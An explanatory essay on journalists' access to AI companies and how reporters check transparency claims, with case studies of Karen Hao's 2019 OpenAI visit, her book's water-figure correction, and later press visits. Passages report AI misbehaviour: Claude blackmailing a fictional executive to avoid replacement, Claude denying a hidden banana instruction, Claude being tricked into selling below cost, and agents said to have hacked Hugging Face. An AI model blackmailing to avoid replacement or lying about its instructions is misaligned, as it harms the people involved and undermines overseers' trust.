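# Journalists' access to AI companies and the checking of company claims about transparency

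## How reporters reach AI companies and what a transparency claim is

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind that run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These companies often make transparency claims, which are public statements about their own openness, such as what research they share, what they disclose about a model, how they govern themselves, and which outsiders they allow to examine their work. Reporters, academics and specialist testing organisations try to check these claims, but repeatedly have difficulty because most of the evidence belongs to the company.

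Anyone with an account can see how a released model answers, but outsiders cannot see what data went into it, how it behaved in tests before release, or which employees objected. Companies also control how quickly the public learns about incidents, even large ones. When OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, NPR's newsroom took several days to grasp how serious the incident was. Brett Neely, who edits NPR's AI coverage, recalled in *For reporters covering AI, keeping up with story* that the facts had come out "in dribs and drabs".

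Company finances were just as opaque until recently. In June 2026 Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* traced widely repeated figures about Anthropic's finances to internal projections that the company had shared while raising funds. The Wall Street Journal and The Information had reported them, but nobody had audited them. Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, pointed out that Anthropic's reported $1.25 billion-a-month deal for xAI's computing power surfaced in a filing by SpaceX.

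On 26 October, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had publicly filed a Form S-1, the registration document that a company submits to the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. The filing ran to nearly 440 pages. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, 88 risk factors filled 93 of them, and Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* reported that a table of the company's contractual obligations was blank in the first confidential draft, in five confidential amendments and in the public filing. Anthropic filled it in on 2 November, and the total was $895.4 billion. The shares began trading later that month, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading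 debut after record IPO* (2026). A listed company has to keep publishing its accounts, but it does not have to publish its training data or the minutes of its safety meetings.

### The routes in

Reporters have a few ways to get information that isn't in such filings, and these ways differ mainly in how much control the company keeps.

A company keeps the most control over an interview when its press office arranges it. The company picks the speaker and can have a publicist in the room. The technology writer Steven Levy told Columbia Journalism Review in 2025 that he got into Microsoft in 1984 by calling and saying he was coming. Now, he said, even the head of a four-person start-up may bring a PR firm to the interview. A company can also refuse the next interview. After Levy's book about Facebook came out, the company told him that he had done a fair job and that no one would get such access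 again.

That threat applies to all access journalism, which is reporting that depends on a subject continuing to grant interviews, visits or early information. It is more serious now that companies can do without reporters. *The AI Sector’s Crass Bid for Media Domination* (Futrelle, 2026) describes technology firms "going direct", or reaching the public through blogs and podcasts they control. Levy thinks AI companies have so far stayed more welcoming than Facebook because they want their stories told, and because what they are building is frightening enough that it is in their interest to let a journalist in "somewhat".

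An embargoed briefing works on similar terms. The company gives chosen reporters a document or demonstration early, and they agree to publish nothing before a set time. This gives the reporters a few hours or days to study what may be a long technical paper, and the company benefits from having all the coverage appear at the same time. The company can also leave any reporter off the next invitation list.

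Early use of a product is better for the reporter, because a test can turn up something the company would not have volunteered. But the company decides who gets a trial account and can close it. After public release, anyone can run the test. One of Neely's first requests to Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, was for grainy security footage of people stuffing a ballot drop box, and he got it. OpenAI later discontinued Sora, so nobody can repeat his test now.

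Companies often ask invited visitors to sign nondisclosure agreements. Adrienne LaFrance, quoted by Talking Biz News, recalled that Facebook's Washington office asked her to sign one on her first visit, and she refused. Many reporters apparently do sign, since the Tow Center's *Critical Reporting and Its Challenges* mentions details from campus visits that "languish" under such agreements. In embedded reporting, a journalist stays longer, spending an agreed period inside the organisation. Karen Hao's three days at OpenAI in 2019, for MIT Technology Review, are the best-known example in AI. Penenberg (2020), in *NYU Journalism Handbook for Students*, advises reporters to negotiate the ethics of such a stay openly with their hosts and never to show them the draft. The host can still restrict what the reporter sees or end the visit.

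A company doesn't control reporters' conversations with current and former employees, but those employees may risk losing a job or shares, or being sued under a non-disparagement clause, a contract term that forbids a person to criticise the company. The law has reduced these risks a little. Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), a law firm, notes that California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on frontier AI, bans retaliation and gag clauses against the employees it covers. It protects disclosures to officials and managers, however, not to newspapers. Insiders are sometimes the only source reporters have, as they were on whether OpenAI had kept a pledge to give 20% of its computing power to safety work.

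A leaked document is harder for a company to take back, though the company can call it outdated or look for the leaker. But somebody chose which pages to leak, and outsiders seldom see the rest. Anthropic's prospectus was an exception. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) records that Reuters had reported parts of it in advance and that the public filing then confirmed those stories.

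Reporters can get company information through two government channels, the courts and public-records requests. In a lawsuit, discovery is the stage at which each side can force the other to hand over documents and give sworn testimony. A judge decides what becomes public, and the company can try to keep the papers private by asking for a seal or settling before they come out. A public-records request goes to a government body, not the company, so it covers only what the company sent to officials or what officials wrote down. The agency decides what to release, but the company can usually object that a passage contains trade secrets. This often leads to redaction, the removal of passages before publication.

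The routes that a company controls are also quick and easy for reporters to use, and this shapes what the public reads. LaFrance argued in Nieman Reports' *Access, Accountability Reporting and Silicon Valley* that some of the world's most powerful companies end up dictating much of their own coverage because reporters often have only what those companies release.

### On the record, on background, off the record

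However a reporter reaches a source, the two have to agree on how she may use what she hears. "On the record" means she may publish everything and name the source. "On background" means she may use the information without the name, usually with some description of the source's position. "Off the record" means she may not use the information at all, although Penenberg allows a reporter to publish the same fact if a second source confirms it on other terms.

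Journalists disagree about the exact definitions of these terms. Penenberg treats "not for attribution" as a separate category from "on background", while a textbook from Oxford University Press treats the two as the same. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Best Practices* therefore recommends describing the agreement in plain words instead of using jargon. Everyone insists that both sides agree beforehand. When an Apple spokesman told LaFrance after an interview that it had been on background all along, she did not accept this.

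These arrangements exist to protect people who take a risk by talking. NPR's *Who said that?* (2025) gives fear of dismissal as one reason for granting anonymity, which only certain senior editors at NPR can approve. Technology companies use the same arrangements for their press officers. Brian Merchant reported in Columbia Journalism Review's *Tech journalism’s ‘on background’ scourge* (2019) that every conversation he had had that year with a representative of the five biggest technology companies was on background.

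His main complaint is that a background briefing puts the company's version into print without a statement that anyone can hold it to later. When he asked Tesla about its phrase "full self-driving hardware", its press team told him that salespeople explained the limits to buyers, but would not let him quote that. This left no on-the-record claim for anyone to test if the explanation was wrong. Some months later, Tesla quietly changed its marketing.

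Some newsrooms have objected to companies' use of background conversations. The Verge told company spokespeople that it would limit these conversations because companies use them to give their view "without being accountable for it", as its editor Nilay Patel wrote in a passage reprinted by Talking Biz News. The Markup's *The Scourge of “On Background” in Silicon Valley* (2020) sets out a stricter rule, under which the site will not print statements from official spokespeople unless it can name them. An exchange described in the article suggests that the rule also improves the answers. A Google spokesman first told a reporter, on background, only that a YouTube video broke no rules. When he learned that his name would appear, he sent the policy itself and the company's finding under it.

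### Four kinds of claim

Transparency claims fall into four groups, and different evidence would settle each.

**Sharing research.** A company promises to publish papers, code or model weights (the numbers that training produces, which let others run the model). OpenAI's name began as such a claim. Because outsiders can count only what a company publishes, they can see that it has become less open but not by how much.

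Developers make most claims about a model's data and tests in a model card or system card, a document that describes the model, its tests and its known risks. Anyone can check whether the card exists and when it was published. Checking whether the test results are right requires either the company's logs or someone who can rerun the tests.

Claims about **internal conduct and governance** are promises about how a company makes decisions, who can overrule whom, and what it will do before releasing a dangerous model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's main safety policy, has sections on governance and on the risk reports it promises to write. Nearly all the evidence for such claims is internal. An exception is the prospectus, which disclosed that Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold a single share carrying 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

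California law now governs some of these claims. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about that compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* caps the penalty at $1 million per violation and lets only the state's Attorney General sue. Anthropic took in $1 million about every twelve minutes in the first nine months of 2026, based on Mint's figure of $33 billion for that period.

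Claims about outside scrutiny concern who may inspect the company and what the inspectors may publish. Outside evaluators are independent organisations that test a developer's models or review its safety practices. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said these evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI took a similar position within days.

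### Making a claim checkable

Amodei's statement is a convenient one to work through, because Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* tested it the following month.

A reporter checking a claim starts by recording its exact words and date, because companies revise web pages and a paraphrase tends to drift towards whatever the reporter suspects. The reporter then decides what would count as keeping the promise, preferably before looking at any evidence. "Without editorial control" is specific enough for this. The company would keep that promise if its contract let evaluators publish their conclusions without its approval, and break it if the contract gave it a veto. The record to look for is therefore the contract, and the witnesses are the people negotiating it.

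The fourth step is to find a source independent of the company. Reuters spoke to people who knew about the talks and saw one existing contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Two employees who read the same memo count as one source, and former employees and evaluators have their own interests. Penenberg notes that most experienced reporters will not use background information until someone else has verified it.

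Last, the reporter asks the company to reply. Penenberg calls this the "no surprises" rule and presents it as a matter of fairness. It also checks the reporter's work, since the company may hold a document that changes the story. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not fit all of its dealings with evaluators. The drawback is that asking can warn the company. Merchant once asked Amazon about stalled clean-energy commitments, heard nothing until his story ran, and then saw the company announce two new clean-energy projects. He suspected that his request had tipped Amazon off, but he could not prove it.

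A check that goes through all these steps can still fail to establish whether a claim is true or false. To call a claim false, the checker needs evidence that contradicts the company's exact words. For example, a company might promise to publish a test report on release day, and an archived page might show that the report went up a month later. That evidence would not show that anyone lied, because people inside the company may have believed the promise when they made it. The California statute has a good-faith exception for this reason.

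A reporter may instead find that a claim is vague, which is a judgment about its wording. Anthropic (2026) says on its Transparency Hub that it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments. This would be true whether the company had kept nearly all of them or only two. A reporter would therefore be wrong to call the statement false, but a reader has to check each commitment to learn how many the company has kept.

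Other claims are clear, but outsiders cannot get the evidence to check them. Until October 2026, for example, only insiders could say whether Anthropic's revenue figure was right. That can change overnight when a company files a prospectus or a judge unseals an exhibit. Until then, it is accurate to print "nobody can check this", though reporters on deadline are tempted by the stronger "this is false". Companies are tempted to treat a claim that no one has disproved as one that they have kept.

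## Three days inside OpenAI: MIT Technology Review, 2019–2020

In August 2019 Karen Hao, who covered AI for MIT Technology Review, spent three days at OpenAI's office in San Francisco. In February 2020 she published what The Nation (2025) calls the first major profile of the organisation, and concluded that OpenAI did not behave the way it described itself. OpenAI then refused to speak to her for three years. It had made several written promises about openness before her visit, so readers can compare her findings with its exact words.

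### What OpenAI had promised

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit research company. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) wrote that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" as papers, blog posts or code. It also said it would share any patents with the world and "freely collaborate" with people at other institutions. These promises covered only research, and OpenAI did not offer to show anyone its offices, accounts or internal arguments. The promise about publishing is also weaker than its reputation, since researchers who are encouraged to publish may still decide not to.

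Over the next few years OpenAI qualified the promise. On an early "About" page, from when it had 60 full-time staff, OpenAI pledged not to "keep information private for private benefit", but said it expected eventually to create formal processes for keeping some technologies private for safety reasons. It went further in its Charter, a statement of principles published in 2018, writing that it published most of its AI research "today" but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It added that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important.

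Anyone who had read the Charter knew that OpenAI planned to publish less. But OpenAI gave only safety and security as reasons, and on the earlier page it had ruled out secrecy for private gain. Whether it kept its word therefore depends on whether it withheld research because the research was dangerous or because it wanted to stay ahead of Google. Outsiders usually can't tell, because they see only that a paper has not appeared, and the founders' private emails about openness did not become public until years later.

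In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, its text generator, for fear that people would misuse it. Many outside experts dismissed the warning as a publicity stunt. Hao eventually concluded that the fear was real. She told Big Think that the decision came from a faction inside OpenAI that wanted to develop AI quickly but release nothing until it was safer. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote in *Our principles* (2026) that the fear was misplaced, but he too describes it as genuine. The sceptics seem to have been wrong about the motive, though they had no way to check it in 2019.

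### How Hao got in

The idea for a profile came from Hao's editor. In *‘It’s not progress, and we can stop it’* (Cadwalladr, 2026), Hao recalled that OpenAI was then "just serious enough for a profile", though not serious enough for the magazine's senior AI reporter. She was early in her career, so she got the job. She emailed OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, a former technology reporter who later co-founded Anthropic. OpenAI replied that it was ready to reintroduce itself to the public and offered her three days to interview its leaders and spend time in the office.

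In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm, whose investors could earn up to a hundred times what they put in, and that July Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion. A friendly profile would have helped OpenAI explain how these changes fitted with its founding as a non-profit in 2015. Its invitation to MIT Technology Review is therefore weak evidence of openness, because a secretive company with similar changes to explain would also have invited a reporter.

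Hao arrived on 7 August. She described the visit in the 2020 profile and again in *Empire of AI* (2025), her book about the company, which MIT Technology Review excerpted. She could not go up to the second and third floors, where the staff had their desks, so the people she interviewed came down to her. A chaperone watched her between interviews. She could not attend some meetings, and researchers kept glancing at the head of communications as they talked, apparently to check that they had not disclosed too much. She had expected to have lunch with employees in the canteen, but OpenAI cancelled that, and Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, took her to a café across the street.

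Hao first met with two of the company's leaders, Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. She began by asking why anyone should spend billions of dollars on this problem when the money could do good elsewhere. She told Cadwalladr that Brockman paused for about 12 seconds. Hao thought the question was easy and took the pause as a bad sign. The pause is weak evidence, since a careful person might well stop to think before answering a reporter, but she would not have seen it if the press office had answered by email.

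### What she could not see from the ground floor

Hao learned only later about two of the best-known details of her visit. After she left, Clark warned employees on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, not to talk to her outside approved conversations. The security guard also received her photograph and instructions to watch for her in case she returned without permission.

Most of the profile's substance came from outside the visit. Hao conducted nearly three dozen interviews with past and current employees, collaborators, friends of the company and other experts. Many insiders insisted on anonymity because they were not authorized to speak or feared retaliation. She also obtained internal documents.

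These sources told Hao things that a chaperoned guest would have been unlikely to learn. They said that OpenAI tied employees' pay to how well they adhered to the Charter, a detail that The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) quoted as a sign of the document's almost religious standing. They also described an unannounced research project that would train a single system on images, text and other data with an enormous amount of computing power. OpenAI kept its interns out of the staff meeting where it revealed the plan. Hao also described an internal communications strategy that treated other AI researchers as an audience to win over.

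The visit still gave her explanations of the organisation from named executives, in their own words, which she could compare with what their staff told her anonymously. It also changed what she looked for. She told Cadwalladr that she had expected to be welcomed "with open arms", and that she started asking more questions when she found how tightly OpenAI controlled what she saw and whom she met.

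### The profile and Altman's email

The profile, *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020), appeared in February 2020. It opened with an annual vote in which employees guessed when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine as capable as a person in all areas) would arrive. Half bet on 15 years or less. Hao's main finding was a "misalignment" between what OpenAI said in public and how it worked in private. She blamed competition and the constant need for money, which she thought had eroded its founding ideals of transparency, openness and collaboration. She called OpenAI "obsessed with maintaining secrecy", with protecting its image and with keeping its employees loyal. The Next Web pointed out at the time that she did not dismiss OpenAI's mission as a sham.

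Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and left in 2018, responded by calling for regulation and more transparency. He also said his confidence in Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, on safety was "not high", according to Inverse's *OpenAI’s idealism was no match for capitalism*. Others thought Hao had been unfair. Subbarao Kambhampati, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, complained that the article had the tone of a hit piece without a revelation to justify it.

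He had a point about the tone. "Obsessed" is a judgment, and readers could not weigh it because they did not know who had supplied the evidence. The unannounced project, by contrast, is a specific fact about research that OpenAI was keeping to itself. It does not show whether OpenAI did so for safety or competitive reasons.

Altman emailed the staff about the article, and Hao later obtained the email and quoted parts of it in her book. He called it a fair criticism that people's perception of OpenAI did not match the reality. He proposed adjusting the company's public messaging but not changing how it worked. He considered the leak of internal documents the most serious issue and told staff that the company was investigating.

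Altman's private message is probably the best single piece of evidence in the case, because he was writing to people who knew the facts and he conceded the point that hurt the company most. The concession is limited, though, since the same gap between perception and reality would exist if OpenAI had announced a change of policy in its Charter and the public had not noticed. It is also not scandalous for a chief executive to worry about a leak. Altman's remedy counts against OpenAI, because he wanted to change what people believed rather than make the company as open as they believed it was.

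In a 2026 conversation with Cadwalladr, Hao gave an account of the email that differs slightly from the one in her book. She recalled Altman telling staff that the article was bad and would affect fundraising, and that they should put their heads down and prove the reporter wrong. The passages she quotes in the book concern messaging and the leak. She was speaking from memory in front of an audience, so the book is more reliable.

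### What closed floors prove

Organisations that invite reporters in usually keep them away from unfinished work, and Hao accepts this. But she told Cadwalladr that such control is "much more normal for a company" than for a non-profit that was supposed to be fully transparent.

By August 2019 OpenAI was no longer simply a non-profit, since it had created its for-profit arm that spring. The phrase "fully transparent" is Hao's, and the word "transparent" appears in neither the founding announcement nor the Charter. She may have heard it in conversation. In The Guardian's *The OpenAI empire*, she recalls people at OpenAI saying that they were transparent and collaborative when they were "actually very secretive". But she does not give a dated statement from OpenAI, and without one it is hard to say that the closed floors contradicted anything the company had said.

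The restrictions also have too many possible explanations to establish OpenAI's motive. A laboratory would keep a reporter away from its desks if it worried about dangerous research, wanted to protect trade secrets from Google, or had staff who disliked being watched. Hao wondered what OpenAI was hiding if it meant to share everything in the end, but OpenAI had already said in its Charter that it would not share everything.

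The visit does support a more modest conclusion, that in 2019 OpenAI handled the press much as any technology company would. That was worth reporting. Even readers who disliked the article accepted that people will expect openness from an organisation called OpenAI, and that most of them would judge it by its name and never read the Charter.

WIRED later ran a much cleaner test that required no access to the company. From its founding, OpenAI had stated in its reports to the US tax authorities that any member of the public could review its governing documents, financial statements and conflict-of-interest rules. WIRED asked for these documents after OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023. According to a summary by OODA Loop, the company sent only a narrow financial statement that left out most of its operations. A spokesman said that since 2022 OpenAI had followed "industry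 standards" by not distributing the other documents.

In that case, OpenAI had made an exact promise, anyone could repeat the request, and the company's own reply confirmed that it had stopped keeping the promise. That conclusion didn't depend on interpreting a pause or a locked door. The spokesman defended the change by saying that OpenAI now did what other companies do. That is also the obvious defence of the closed floors, and it works better there because OpenAI had never told anyone they could see those floors.

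OpenAI now makes a different promise about its own openness. In *Our principles*, published in April 2026, Altman promises to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he does not promise to publish research. A reporter could check this promise by comparing successive versions of the principles and looking for changes that OpenAI had not explained.

### Reporting a book without the company

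Hao told Cadwalladr that the break with OpenAI alarmed her at first and made her wonder whether she had misunderstood her job. Her mentors told her not to play "the access game", because a reporter who loses one way in can always find another. OpenAI has since given other reporters access. Its press team invited Hao to interview employees at headquarters for her book *Empire of AI*, but The Nation reports that it then withdrew the invitation.

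She wrote the book from outside OpenAI. According to its own note, it draws on over 300 interviews with around 260 people, of whom more than 90 were current or former OpenAI executives and employees. Cadwalladr gives the total as over 250 people, and Big Think as more than 260 "employed by or close to the company". Big Think's description makes the group sound closer to OpenAI than it was, since many of the interviewees who had not worked there worked for rival companies or lived in places that the industry had affected.

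Ninety insiders is still far more than a press office would arrange for a reporter to interview. A reporter who has already lost her access also doesn't have to worry about losing future invitations. But insiders who agree to interviews are not a random sample, and people who left unhappy may be more willing to talk. Interviewing many insiders makes it more likely that a reporter will find someone who witnessed the events she describes, but it doesn't establish that she found one for any particular claim.

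Asking the company for a reply also did little to test the book. Hao told Big Think that OpenAI had not responded to the book at all, which would mean it had not pointed out any errors to readers. Just before publication, Altman posted that some books about him were coming out and recommended the two he had taken part in. There were only three, so Hao read this as advice to skip hers.

### The water figure

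The book contained a large error unrelated to OpenAI. In a chapter on the environmental costs of AI, Hao wrote about residents of Cerrillos, a municipality in greater Santiago, Chile, who were fighting Google's proposed data centre there. She wrongly stated that the data centre could use more than one thousand times as much water as the municipality's entire population of about 88,000.

Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism group in Washington, read this in late 2025 and did not believe it. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them work on AI risk. Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, took the numbers from Hao's endnote. Google had told the Chilean authorities that the centre could use 169 litres of drinking water a second, or 5,329,584,000 litres a year. Hao gave the residents' use in 2019 as 5,097,946 litres,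 which makes the centre's figure about 1,045 times as large.

The division is correct, but the second number is impossible. For 88,000 people, 5,097,946 litres a year is about 0.16 litres each per day, less than a glass of water for drinking, cooking and washing. Masley suspected that someone had recorded cubic metres as litres. A cubic metre is 1,000 litres, so the corrected figure would be about 160 litres per person per day, close to the 180 he gives as the Chilean average.

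In a public exchange of comments with Masley, Hao explained that the figure was the local water agency's answer to a freedom-of-information request. The number had looked strange to her too, and before publication she had asked her collaborator, a Chilean journalist, to find out whether the agency had mixed up its units. The agency never replied. Hao and her collaborator then consulted Chilean journalists and organisations that had followed the dispute, and she printed the number after they corroborated it.

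The mistake got past a reporter who had noticed the problem and asked for help. The corroboration was weak because people who follow the same dispute may well have got their figures from the same place. Their agreement also didn't change the fact that nobody can live on 0.16 litres of water a day. Masley settled the question with a different document, which put the water demand of the whole local system at 54,148,639 cubic metres, with Cerrillos accounting for roughly a tenth. That is about 5.4 million cubic metres, almost the same number that Hao's endnote gave in litres.

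In her first reply, Hao promised to contact the agency again, in person if necessary, but did not concede the error, and some readers criticised her for that. She soon acknowledged the problem in a Twitter thread and thanked Masley for raising it, according to a WIRED story republished by Undark (2025). On 17 December Hao (2025) published a full correction with an image of the Chilean document, in which the agency had labelled cubic metres as litres. She accepted that checking the number against common sense would have caught the mistake, and took full responsibility.

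With the right units, the residents used 5,097,946,720 litres in 2019, and the ratio falls by a factor of a thousand, from 1,045 to 1.045. In the new sentence, the data centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos" over a year. That is still a striking claim about one building, and it supports the residents' complaint.

Hao and Masley still disagree about the figure of 169 litres a second, the most Google would have been permitted to draw. Masley argues that data centres rarely come near their limit, and points to Google's site in The Dalles, Oregon, which used about 20% of a similar permit in a year. On that basis, the Chilean centre would use roughly a fifth as much water as the residents. Hao kept the maximum because researchers do not agree on how much to discount it for a centre that does not yet exist, and because companies sometimes ask for more water later.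 Amazon, for example, sought a 48% increase for three data centres in Aragon, Spain. Hao's wording, "could use", is accurate for a permitted maximum, but Masley's rough estimate is a better guide to what the centre would probably use.

Masley's post also contains an arithmetic error. He converts an expected 3.8 million litres a day into 1.767 billion litres a year, but 365 days at that rate come to about 1.39 billion. The error makes little difference to his argument, because correcting it only lowers the centre's share of the local water system from about 3.3% to about 2.6%, and he had rounded the share to 3%.

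Hao corrected a second passage. Citing researchers at the University of California, Riverside, she had written that worldwide demand for AI could "consume" 1.1 trillion to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. Their figure was for withdrawal, which is all the water that data centres and the power stations supplying them would take from a source, including what they later return. Consumption covers only the water that evaporates, which the researchers put at about a tenth as much. Hao changed "consume" to "use" and described the water as "predominantly" fresh.

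Masley had other objections to the chapter, among them that Hao made farms and industry's heavy water use in Uruguay sound unusual when most countries have a similar split. He still disagrees with her on some points, but in December he praised her for being direct and for fixing the two biggest problems.

The Carnegie Endowment later overstated the error. In July 2026 it released a podcast by Bateman and Masley (2026) and advertised it as explaining why a bestselling book "overestimated AI's water use by one thousand times". Hao had understated how much water one Chilean municipality used, and so had exaggerated a comparison with one proposed building. Her figure for the building itself came from Google's filing.

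Masley could find the mistake because Hao had printed her arithmetic and named the source of each number in an endnote, which allowed any reader to check it. Readers cannot do the same with what anonymous OpenAI employees told her, because she has promised not to reveal who they are.

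## Invited visits to Anthropic and OpenAI since 2023

OpenAI shut Hao out after her profile, but since 2023 both OpenAI and Anthropic have invited other reporters in, on very different terms. Steven Levy sat in on meetings at Anthropic for Wired, and Gideon Lewis-Kraus of The New Yorker went back there four or five times. Thomas Smith of SFGate could wander around part of OpenAI's headquarters, but the seminar he had come for was off the record. With several visits to compare, one can ask whether reporters write more favorably about a company that lets them in.

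### Levy and Roose at Anthropic

Levy's profile of Anthropic appeared in 2025. He told Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) in an interview that he had attended some of the company's meetings and interviewed Dario Amodei several times. Anthropic thought this access was useful for the company. Levy believes his reputation for fair stories helped him, and he says he always tells companies where a story is going.

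In the meetings, staff kept bringing up Claude and treated it almost as another employee, which gave Levy a theme he had not planned. He told CJR that what he finds inside a place is always more interesting than what he expected.

What Levy heard in the meetings is better evidence that employees rely on Claude than a statement from Amodei, because people mentioned it while discussing other business. But they knew a reporter was in the room, and Anthropic, which sells Claude to other companies, had no reason to hide how much its own staff used it. Levy also could not tell from a meeting how well Claude did the work. He could check whether Amodei's statements were consistent across interviews and with what he heard from staff and outside critics.

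Kevin Roose visited Anthropic for The New York Times in 2023. In a passage that Willison (2023) reproduced on his blog, Roose wrote that not every conversation was about existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity, but that "dread was a dominant theme". He said he felt like a food writer at a fashionable new restaurant whose kitchen staff wanted to talk only about food poisoning.

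Roose could establish for himself that employees talked to him this way, but not that their fears were justified or that the people he met were typical. It is also unclear whether the passage helped or hurt Anthropic. The company presents itself as the one that takes the dangers of AI seriously, and frightened employees support that description, so a dark article about Anthropic can also be good publicity for it.

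### The New Yorker's two floors

Lewis-Kraus's article, "What Is Claude? Anthropic Doesn't Know, Either", came out in February 2026. On The New Yorker's podcast *The Political Scene*, transcribed in StationLM's *Can Anthropic Control What It's Building?* (2026), he explained how he got access to the company. He wrote to Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder he had met about ten years earlier, when Olah worked at Google. He told Olah that the article would not be about corporate power, geopolitics or regulation. He wanted to learn from ordinary researchers, rather than executives, what anyone could say with certainty about how these models work. He asked for seven or eight months and four or five visits, and was surprised when Anthropic agreed.

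He thinks the pitch helped. It was honest, and he chose the subject himself, but it also meant Anthropic knew before his first visit that he would leave some of the most awkward subjects to others.

In Fresh Air's *Do the people building the AI chatbot Claude understand what they've created?* (2026), the presenter said Lewis-Kraus had "spent months inside" Anthropic. He made four or five visits over that time, which is much less access than the phrase suggests. Anthropic opened two floors to outsiders. One had a coffee shop, conference rooms and desks where staff did work that a passing visitor could safely see, and the other had the cafeteria. He tried to see the rest of the building and failed. Press minders, whom he described as gracious, gentle and firm, accompanied him throughout his visits.

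He spoke to about 75 employees. By his account, their views covered almost the whole range, from wanting to stop building these systems to finding the fear of catastrophe ridiculous. He conceded "some selection bias" in whom he met, because he knew which research he wanted to follow. On Fresh Air, he said that everyone at Anthropic seemed to trust each other and that the people he met seemed to have great integrity. He may well be right, but a visitor with a minder would find it hard to discover conflict among the staff.

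He witnessed some of what he reported. Josh Batson, a mathematician on the team that studies what happens inside Claude, gave the model a secret instruction to steer every conversation towards bananas and never admit it. When Batson asked about quantum mechanics, Claude compared the uncertainty principle to not knowing whether a banana is ripe until you open it. When asked why it had mentioned bananas, it denied doing so, and its text described a nervous cough. Batson raised the possibility that the model was lying, then opened an internal tool that displays the associations active inside it. The tool showed anxiety alongside playfulness and performance, which suggested that Claude was treating the exchange as a game.

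Anyone with an account could try the first half of this demonstration, since it needs only a written instruction. The second half depended on Anthropic's tool and on Batson's interpretation of its results. Lewis-Kraus could see that the tool produced those results, but he could not independently check whether "playful" was the right label for what it detected.

He also described Project Vend, in which Claude ran a small shop from a fridge in Anthropic's cafeteria. Employees tricked it with invented discount codes and talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below their market price, and the shop's net worth fell by about 17% in a single day. He saw the fridge, but that day was in April 2025, before his first visit in May, so he had to rely on other people or on records for what happened. Andon Labs, the AI safety company that ran the project with Anthropic, could provide a second account,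 but it is not a disinterested source.

Software engineers had told him that the share of code they wrote by hand had fallen from 100% to 60% in four or five months, and to 20% by September. When The New Yorker called to check the article, one of them updated his own share to zero. The call made the article more current and confirmed that the engineer stood by his estimate, but verifying the estimate itself would have required looking at the code.

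The best check on any of the company's claims in his account came from someone with no access to the company. Anthropic had published an experiment in which Claude handled email for a fictional company and learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to expose the affair. Critics said the model had merely recognised the plot of a corporate thriller. One pseudonymous critic rebuilt the scenario in a more realistic form to prove this, and found that Claude blackmailed the executive just as often. His result is good evidence because he had expected the opposite and did not need Anthropic's permission to run the test.

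The limits of the visits became apparent the same month, when the Wall Street Journal reported that the US military had used Claude in the operation that captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic would not discuss it. When Fresh Air asked Lewis-Kraus about it, he had to rely on the newspaper's reporting like everyone else, and he guessed from it that Anthropic had been caught by surprise. He had told Olah at the start that he would not write about this sort of thing.

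The result was not promotional, however. When asked on the podcast whether the people building these systems feel in control of them, Lewis-Kraus said "No" three times, then added that the builders think they are still a couple of steps ahead.

### A seminar and a dinner at OpenAI's invitation

Anthropic let Lewis-Kraus quote its researchers but kept him to two floors. OpenAI gave Smith nearly the opposite terms in May 2026, when it invited him and several colleagues to an off-the-record educational seminar. Before the seminar began, staff let them walk around fairly freely but told them not to take photographs. Smith (2026) described the visit for SFGate in *I went inside OpenAI's secretive San Francisco headquarters*.

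Smith found a player piano with no stool, toothbrushes in the bathrooms, and a booth with a giant papier-mâché frog, where he picked up a pamphlet about human flourishing. He could check all of this himself by looking. He also guessed from the pamphlet's prose that ChatGPT had almost certainly written it. He tells readers nothing about what OpenAI said to the reporters in the seminar, which was the purpose of the visit.

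He took the invitation as a sign that OpenAI was becoming less closed, partly because he had once accused it of lobotomising ChatGPT. OpenAI had covered its walls with long, carefully made signs about its origins and future that reminded him of museum exhibits. He concluded that the company had realised other people would tell its story if it did not, which need not mean that it wanted anyone to check that story.

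In August 2025, a week after OpenAI released its GPT-5 models and angered many users by cutting off older ones, ten reporters had dinner at a San Francisco restaurant with Sam Altman, two other executives and members of the company's communications team. Casey Newton wrote in Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* that the conversation was on the record until dessert, when the executives made some further remarks off the record. He said that technology companies normally make their chief executives available on such occasions only off the record, if at all. He welcomed the change and also called the dinner damage control.

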